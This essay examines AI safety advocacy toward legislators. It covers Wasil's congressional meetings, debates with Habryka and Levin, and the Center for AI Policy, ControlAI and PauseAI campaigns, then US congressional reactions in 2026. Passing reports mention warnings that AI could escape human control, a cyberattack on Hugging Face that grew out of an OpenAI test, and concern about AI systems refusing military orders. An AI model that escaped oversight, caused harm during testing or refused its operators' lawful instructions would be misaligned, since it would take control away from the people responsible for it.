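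Habryka focuses on whether advocates disclose their affiliations, a subject Wasil says little about. Wasil doesn't say whether EA ever came up in his meetings. When he asks people to be more open, he means about their beliefs and the policies they support, not their connections. He later removed references to EAs from his dialogue without giving a reason, but the edits don't show that he hid anything from Congressional offices.

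Both men see value in some distance from EA. Wasil says he often thinks more clearly away from "mainstream EAs", whose subtle pressures can stop him from considering certain ideas, though he doesn't recommend avoiding them altogether. Habryka agrees that people with genuine concerns about EA may want to leave it. But he wants them to acknowledge that the network exists and has power, so he would presumably object to someone who stops identifying with EA but keeps the connections.

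Wasil and Habryka disagreed most clearly about the value of advocacy, at least in 2022. That year, Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez argued on LessWrong that more people should work on "buying time", meaning projects that delay dangerous AI or make AI companies more careful. They thought 40–60% of AI alignment researchers should do this, up from roughly 20%. Most of their examples involved AI companies and machine learning researchers, and they said they had little experience with government.

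In the top comment, which he labelled a "quick rant", Habryka said he thought the world would be a lot worse if more people followed the advice, even though such projects were among his top candidates for how to spend his own time. His main fear was that a community organised around political advocacy would "go insane", because advocates are always tempted to exaggerate or lie to gain power. He also expected warnings about powerful AI to make people want to build it so they could have a say in how it was used. Wasil later raised a similar worry about Washington's "standard playbook".

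Another user asked Habryka why advocates couldn't sacrifice a little integrity to win power, then regain their integrity once the problem was solved. Habryka replied that a group with money and talented people attracts outsiders who want to redirect those resources, and that the group is less able to resist them once its own reasoning gets worse. He also mentioned a thought experiment in which Gandhi is offered a pill that would make him slightly more willing to commit murder. Each pill he takes weakens his objection to the next one.

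Larsen and colleagues weren't proposing to deceive anyone. They warned that many of these projects could do serious harm, and they preferred outreach that could reveal their own mistakes. Habryka's comment is better read as a warning about sending thousands of inexperienced people into advocacy than as an objection to a trip like Wasil's. A year later, he gave public statements, which are also a form of advocacy, much of the credit for moving policy.

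### The case for diplomacy

Trevor Levin, who posts as tlevin, made a good case for caution in 2024. He helped Open Philanthropy decide which AI governance work to fund, but he was writing in a personal capacity. He argued that AI safety advocates think too much about widening the Overton window and too little about how a radical proposal can backfire. He said policymakers have little time, so they rely on quick signs that a group is credible and that others agree with it. If the group's proposal sounds outlandish, they may also dismiss its allies and its more modest ideas. Levin thinks the more effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins, which do some good immediately and leave less to ask for later. He knew of little systematic evidence either way and asked readers for some.

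Wasil replied to tlevin that he had asked roughly 20–40 policymakers outside the field what annoyed them about meetings, and none had complained that people's ideas were too radical. He concluded that visitors do damage by being uninformed, rude or vague about what they want. This evidence is useful but limited, since policymakers who find a visitor's ideas absurd may just stop answering emails. Wasil also pointed out that opponents of regulation have a strong incentive to call almost any rule radical.

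Levin replied that an unfamiliar or radical idea needs a better explanation, so the two kinds of failure tend to go together. His example was a new agency to license the training of AI models, which was almost exactly the proposal Wasil had taken to Congress. Levin considered it both outside the Overton window and procedurally very complicated.

Wasil and Levin also disagreed about Yudkowsky's *TIME* article, which called for a halt to large training runs and for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres. Wasil counted it among the interventions that had helped. Levin regularly heard people cite "bombing datacenters" as evidence that those worried about AI were extreme or didn't understand politics, though he admitted that it sometimes seemed to make milder ideas look reasonable. He had no such complaint about the CAIS statement, because he saw warning the public about a danger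 as very different from demanding radical action. An advocate could therefore be completely direct about extinction and still follow Levin's advice by asking for something modest.

Levin's best example of a small win was President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report information about their most powerful models. Levin expected the government to build on the office and legal authority behind this rule. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the gain was easier to reverse than Levin had hoped. The reversal doesn't vindicate the radical approach, because Congress hadn't passed a licensing law either. Another user, who had long worked in Washington, argued that Congress now passes fewer but bigger bills and therefore rewards big requests. But some of those are must-pass bills to which members attach many small proposals, so a modest request fits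 well there.

### Habryka's later view

Habryka seems to have become more pessimistic about his own side. In a comment that appears to be his, probably from late 2025, he denies that the AI safety community has much integrity or honour. He thinks outsiders should be warier of it than of a typical university department, company or religion, though less wary than of the leading AI companies or the US military. He argues that its members are unusually capable and often willing to bend rules for a good outcome, so they plan more carefully how to change what others believe. Other users strongly disagreed. One called the claim "wild", and another said they had noticed nothing of the kind in ten years in the community. Habryka's ranking is a personal impression, based largely on FTX and a few other notorious cases.

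Habryka also criticises advocates who speak bluntly about extinction. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, criticised AI policy organisations for avoiding the subject and presented ControlAI's open approach as better. In the comments, Habryka said that an earlier ControlAI campaign against deepfakes seemed misleading to him. He accused it of using cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that the group cared less about deepfakes than about slowing down AI. Alfour rejected this and defended the campaign's arguments, such as that fraudsters can easily clone someone's voice from a ten-second clip. But Alfour also wrote in his post that ControlAI took on short campaigns, including the one on deepfakes, to start bringing in funding. This gives Habryka's suspicion some support, although a group can need money and still believe what it says about deepfakes.

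## Is meeting staff worth the effort, and what did later campaigns find?

The LessWrong commenter trevor, who tried AI policy work in 2018, doubted that meetings like Wasil's could change much. He argued that the offices that are easiest to get into have the least power. If he is right, an advocate can have dozens of pleasant meetings without speaking to anyone who could advance a bill.

Wasil replied that advocates can usually guess which few committees will matter. That is only a partial answer, because knowing the right committee doesn't get you a meeting with its chair.

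Trevor also thought that lobbyists shape the bills, and later evidence supports him. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the watchdog group POGO, reports that AI companies' spending on lobbying jumped in the third quarter of 2026, as both parties criticised the industry and regulation became more likely. A visitor from a small nonprofit is outmatched, but the companies presumably wouldn't pay for that access if they thought talking to Congress was useless.

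### Research or outreach

In another exchange under the dialogue, John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asked what people in AI governance do all day if so few of them talk to congressional staffers. Zach Stein-Perlman, who worked on AI governance, defended research. Wasil thought the field put too little into outreach and had few proposals close to the text of a bill.

Wasil and Stein-Perlman could both be right, as long as more of the research produces something a staffer can edit, because working out the details of a bill is closer to a researcher's job than a lobbyist's.

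Green-Lowe, who ran CAIP, the group Wasil helped start, took Wasil's side more strongly in a series of posts in 2025. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn pages, he counted the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers on US AI governance and about 56 full-time advocates. He estimated that counting the advocacy some researchers do would still leave nearly three researchers for every advocate. He thinks this is the wrong way round, because research only changes what AI companies do if somebody takes it to people with power. He compares researchers to surveyors on a building site, saying that a crew of 1,000 can make good use of a surveyor, but in a crew of two, both people should be putting up walls.

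His count is rough because he sorted people largely by job title, and others can't easily check it because he kept the list private. He was also trying to raise money for an advocacy group. But even if he misplaced a few dozen people, researchers would still outnumber advocates. His comparison with a building site is weaker. Everyone on a building site knows what a finished house looks like, while people in AI governance still disagree about which rules would prevent a catastrophe, and more advocates won't settle that.

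### The Center for AI Policy

CAIP is the most direct test of Wasil's approach, because it also met with congressional staff, but for much longer and with a bill to promote. It launched in June 2023 with four volunteers who had no political experience. By spring 2025, with an average of roughly six full-time staff, it had held 406 congressional meetings, about six to eight times as many as Wasil.

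Green-Lowe says his group met most of the people responsible for AI policy in the House and Senate about once a quarter, for half an hour. They also met repeatedly with legislative directors and committee lawyers. This partly answers trevor, since a small group did reach some of the staff he considered important. Green-Lowe was startled by how many staffers had never heard that AI could pose a catastrophic risk. Staffers often asked him what some other group thought of his policy, because offices prefer to back bills with a good chance of passing.

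CAIP published its model legislation, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2024. A year later it rewrote the bill to appeal more to Republicans, with more private auditing and less bureaucracy. The new version would require companies to get their most advanced systems audited, and a small government office could block a release if it wasn't satisfied with the audit. The bill would also set security rules for the largest data centres and let groups of people sue over an AI disaster that cost them at least $1 billion.

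The meetings produced some public results. CAIP endorsed about a dozen bills, and three of the sponsoring offices quoted it in their press releases. It was the only group listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, which would have spent $5 million on ways for laboratories to check who buys their synthetic DNA. Green-Lowe thought it was "pretty insane" that no other group had endorsed the bill.

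Three offices also accepted CAIP's edits to their own draft bills, for example to keep safety officials financially independent. This is probably the best evidence that CAIP had influence, because changing a bill goes beyond politeness. Green-Lowe wouldn't name the offices because that would breach Washington norms, so outsiders must rely on his account.

None of the three bills passed. Green-Lowe blames the 118th Congress, which sat in 2023 and 2024 and passed very little. That is a fair excuse for CAIP, but it is less reassuring to anyone deciding whether to fund the next group, since advocates can't choose their Congress. CAIP also submitted fifteen proposals for the yearly defence and spending bills, which Congress more or less has to pass, and was still following up on them when he wrote.

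By then it was running out of money because its usual donors had declined to fund it. Green-Lowe said it would have to shut within 30 days unless it found other funders, and it appears to have closed later in 2025. The closure resulted from donors' decisions, so it is weak evidence of how Congress saw the group. But an advocate's relationships with staff are hard to hand over, so the people who held the 406 meetings probably took much of what they had built with them when they left.

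Green-Lowe expected staffers who knew CAIP from these meetings to ask for its advice after a "warning shot", meaning an incident that frightens people into acting before a real catastrophe. He didn't expect Congress to pass a strong law straight away. On this view, a meeting in 2024 might only be useful in 2026 or later, and only if the advocate is still around.

### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI started in the UK and met mostly with lawmakers rather than their staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with more than 70 UK parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, plus eight meetings with staff only. She recommends Wasil's dialogue to anyone who wants to do the same in the US.

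Much of what she found matches his account. Cold emails worked better than she expected. Around 80–85% of the parliamentarians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for small tasks, and they liked being able to ask "silly questions". Following up repeatedly never annoyed anyone, and some people thanked her for it. She thinks staffers are the best people to try new arguments on, because they ask more questions and say when they don't understand something.

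She also heard objections that Wasil doesn't mention. One parliamentarian was sure that a company's board would stop any AI system that was too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". Others were defeatist, asking how governments would manage something this powerful if they couldn't even get videos of suicides taken off the internet.

The biggest difference from Wasil's trip is that ControlAI made the same clear request each time, asking lawmakers to publicly support a campaign that acknowledged the concern about extinction and called for targeted regulation of the most advanced AI systems. One in three agreed, although people had told ControlAI at the outset that no lawmaker would sign anything so strongly worded.

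García Martínez advises introducing extinction risk with the 2023 CAIS statement, as Wasil did once it was out. If she simply tells a parliamentarian that AI poses an extinction risk, they ask how, and she has to prove it as a stranger from a campaign group. Instead, she first shows them the list of signatories, which includes Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman, and then explains what worries the signatories. When some parliamentarians reply that technology bosses are just hyping their product, she points to scientists with no company to promote and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

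ControlAI's campaign is useful evidence in the argument over candour because it shows that many lawmakers will sign a warning about extinction. But ControlAI didn't offer a milder statement to a comparable group, so nobody knows how many more would have signed one.

The campaign has since grown a lot. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 US congressional offices, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea Miotti, 2026). More than 110 UK lawmakers supported it, and ControlAI put its success rate at about one in two. At least 100 of the 279 lawmakers were in Canada and Germany, which leaves at most 179 in the UK. A one-in-two rate would therefore give no more than about 90 UK supporters, so some of the 110 presumably signed without a briefing.

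The results in Canada are good but less striking. Ishual (2026), in *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!*, describes briefing more than 135 Canadian lawmakers, nearly a third of the country's parliament, almost single-handedly since July 2025. More than 40 parliamentarians there publicly support ControlAI's statement, which would be about 30% of those briefed if all the supporters had a briefing first.

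Signing carries little political risk, though, and less for some politicians than others. Just over a third of the first 70 UK parliamentarians to sign were members of the House of Lords, who never have to face voters. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Luciana Berger, who is leading ControlAI's push to have AI recognised as a security threat, is also a member of the Lords. Almost a third of the 70 were in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, which don't make law for the whole UK. Trevor's objection applies here too, since the people who were easiest to sign up may not have been the ones with the most power.

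Beyond collecting signatures, ControlAI says its work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In March 2026, a supporter proposed amending a UK cybersecurity bill to recognise that superintelligent AI could threaten national security and "escape human oversight". This is close to the mix of security and loss of control that Wasil now recommends. The House of Commons had yet to consider the amendment when *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* came out.

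*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* compares the campaign with eight others in the UK on how quickly each recruited politicians, how many staff it had and what advantages it started with. It concludes that giving ControlAI more money is probably among the most cost-effective options for people who take the risk of extinction from superintelligence seriously. That could be true, but the comparison is about recruiting supporters, and many campaigns recruit well without changing anything. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, won the backing of most MPs and ended in a law, the Climate Change Act 2008. ControlAI has about 110 supporters, far fewer than a majority of MPs, and many of them are outside the Commons.

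In the US, ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025, asking for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence. This figure combines members and staffers, so it is hard to compare with the British one. More than 30,000 people in the US and UK have also used ControlAI's online tools to send over 160,000 messages to their lawmakers.

Some experimental evidence suggests that this kind of pressure can work. Researchers in New Hampshire and Michigan randomly chose which state legislators would hear from constituents about a bill, and the contact raised support by about 20% and 12%, respectively. But those legislators were voting on ordinary state bills, and congressional staff tend to give much more weight to messages people write themselves than to ones they send by clicking a button.

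### PauseAI's volunteers

PauseAI US campaigns for an international halt to frontier AI development. In April 2026, dozens of its volunteers from 18 states met with their representatives' offices in Washington, and close to 100 people joined a rally outside the Capitol on 13 April, according to De Simone's *A future worth fighting for*. The volunteers asked for a treaty to pause AI development and for public statements about the risk of extinction. They were also prepared to make a more modest request, for support of a bipartisan bill on evaluating the risks of advanced AI.

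As constituents of the members whose offices they visited, these volunteers had an advantage that Wasil apparently lacked. But some met only with Democrats' offices, which had little say over Republican-controlled committees. One member of Congress was due to join a meeting but got stuck at a vote and could only drop in to say hello. The staff asked good questions, including how soon dangerous AI might arrive. The volunteers got access and some signs of interest, but no commitment yet that would count as a result.

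### Congress in 2026

In 2023, Wasil thought Congress was unusually open to hearing about AI risk but might not stay that way. He saw a danger that the subject would become partisan, and he expected that it would be very hard to pass any legislation.

Congress has become more open since then. Amram (2026), in *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?*, counts 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress who have made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. An AI model did the first round of grading. Amram then checked the grades for nearly all the senators but fewer of the House members, so the House count is less reliable. The similar survey from January 2026 had found only a few members who took even AGI seriously. The two surveys used different scoring, so comparing them doesn't show how much Congress changed, but at least some of the increase is probably real.

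In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits the resignation with drawing public attention to AI safety. On 9 September, Common Dreams' *'This Is an Emergency'* (2026) was still reporting criticism of Congress for ignoring such warnings. The next day, lawmakers were calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). On 11 September, Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quoted a House Democrat as saying, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency".

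Wasil's worry about partisanship has partly come true. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes Republicans who dismissed the warnings as a money grab by the AI companies. They seemed to trust the technology much more than its makers. García Martínez met the same suspicion in Britain, and it's a problem for anyone whose best argument is a list of names that includes the heads of those companies. But opinion doesn't strictly follow party lines. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, is among the companies' harshest critics.

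Wasil was right that passing anything would be hard. *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026) lists half a dozen AI bills and drafts that existed in November, most of them modest. Even a Senate draft linked to the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican majority leader, John Thune, had reached an impasse in September.

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month is by far the most ambitious. It would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development and create a new federal agency. It had not become law by early December. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

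ethanelasky thinks a bipartisan safety bill might pass in the next session, and that its wording is still up for grabs. Some drafts would have the government license outside organisations to evaluate AI systems. People involved in the drafting described conditions such as allowing only for-profit organisations, or barring those that take money from funders tied to the AI companies. Conditions like these could shut out METR, one of the best-known independent evaluators. An advocate who knows the right staffer could do a lot of good here with one sentence, and no count of meetings or signatures would show it.

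### Why the timing settles little

The order of events doesn't show whether three years of meetings contributed to the change in Congress after Coxon resigned. The warning might have caused the same alarm if no advocate had ever visited, or members might have taken it seriously because their staff had already heard the argument several times.

There are other explanations too. LaCasse reports that Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had grown out of one of OpenAI's own tests, and Hawley called OpenAI's conduct "reckless". An incident like that gives a senator a reason to act whether or not anyone has briefed the office about loss of control.

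Political groups focused on AI also spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms, and $44.4 million of it came from groups that favour more regulation, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026). Members of Congress can learn from pollsters how much voters care about the issue. In an exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote.

PauseAI's volunteers visited Congress at the start of one week in April. That Thursday, a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI that turned to fears of "destruction", according to the Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). The visits may have had no influence on the roundtable, though the timing would make it easy for the volunteers to claim some credit. Lawmakers there also worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, AI-generated pornography of real people,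 and AI systems refusing to let the military use lethal force, none of which PauseAI had come to talk about.

Green-Lowe's idea that meetings become useful after a warning shot is harder to dismiss, because September looked a lot like the moment he had been preparing for. CAIP seems to have closed by then, so it couldn't find out whether the staffers would have called. But ethanelasky still lists CAIP's model bill, the Responsible AI Act, among the ambitious proposals to have ready in case something worse happens.

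Comparing offices that had a briefing with offices that didn't would help a little, but those that accept one were probably more interested to begin with. A campaign that emails every lawmaker anyway could avoid this bias by inviting a random half first, then counting how many in each half sponsor or amend a bill before inviting the rest.
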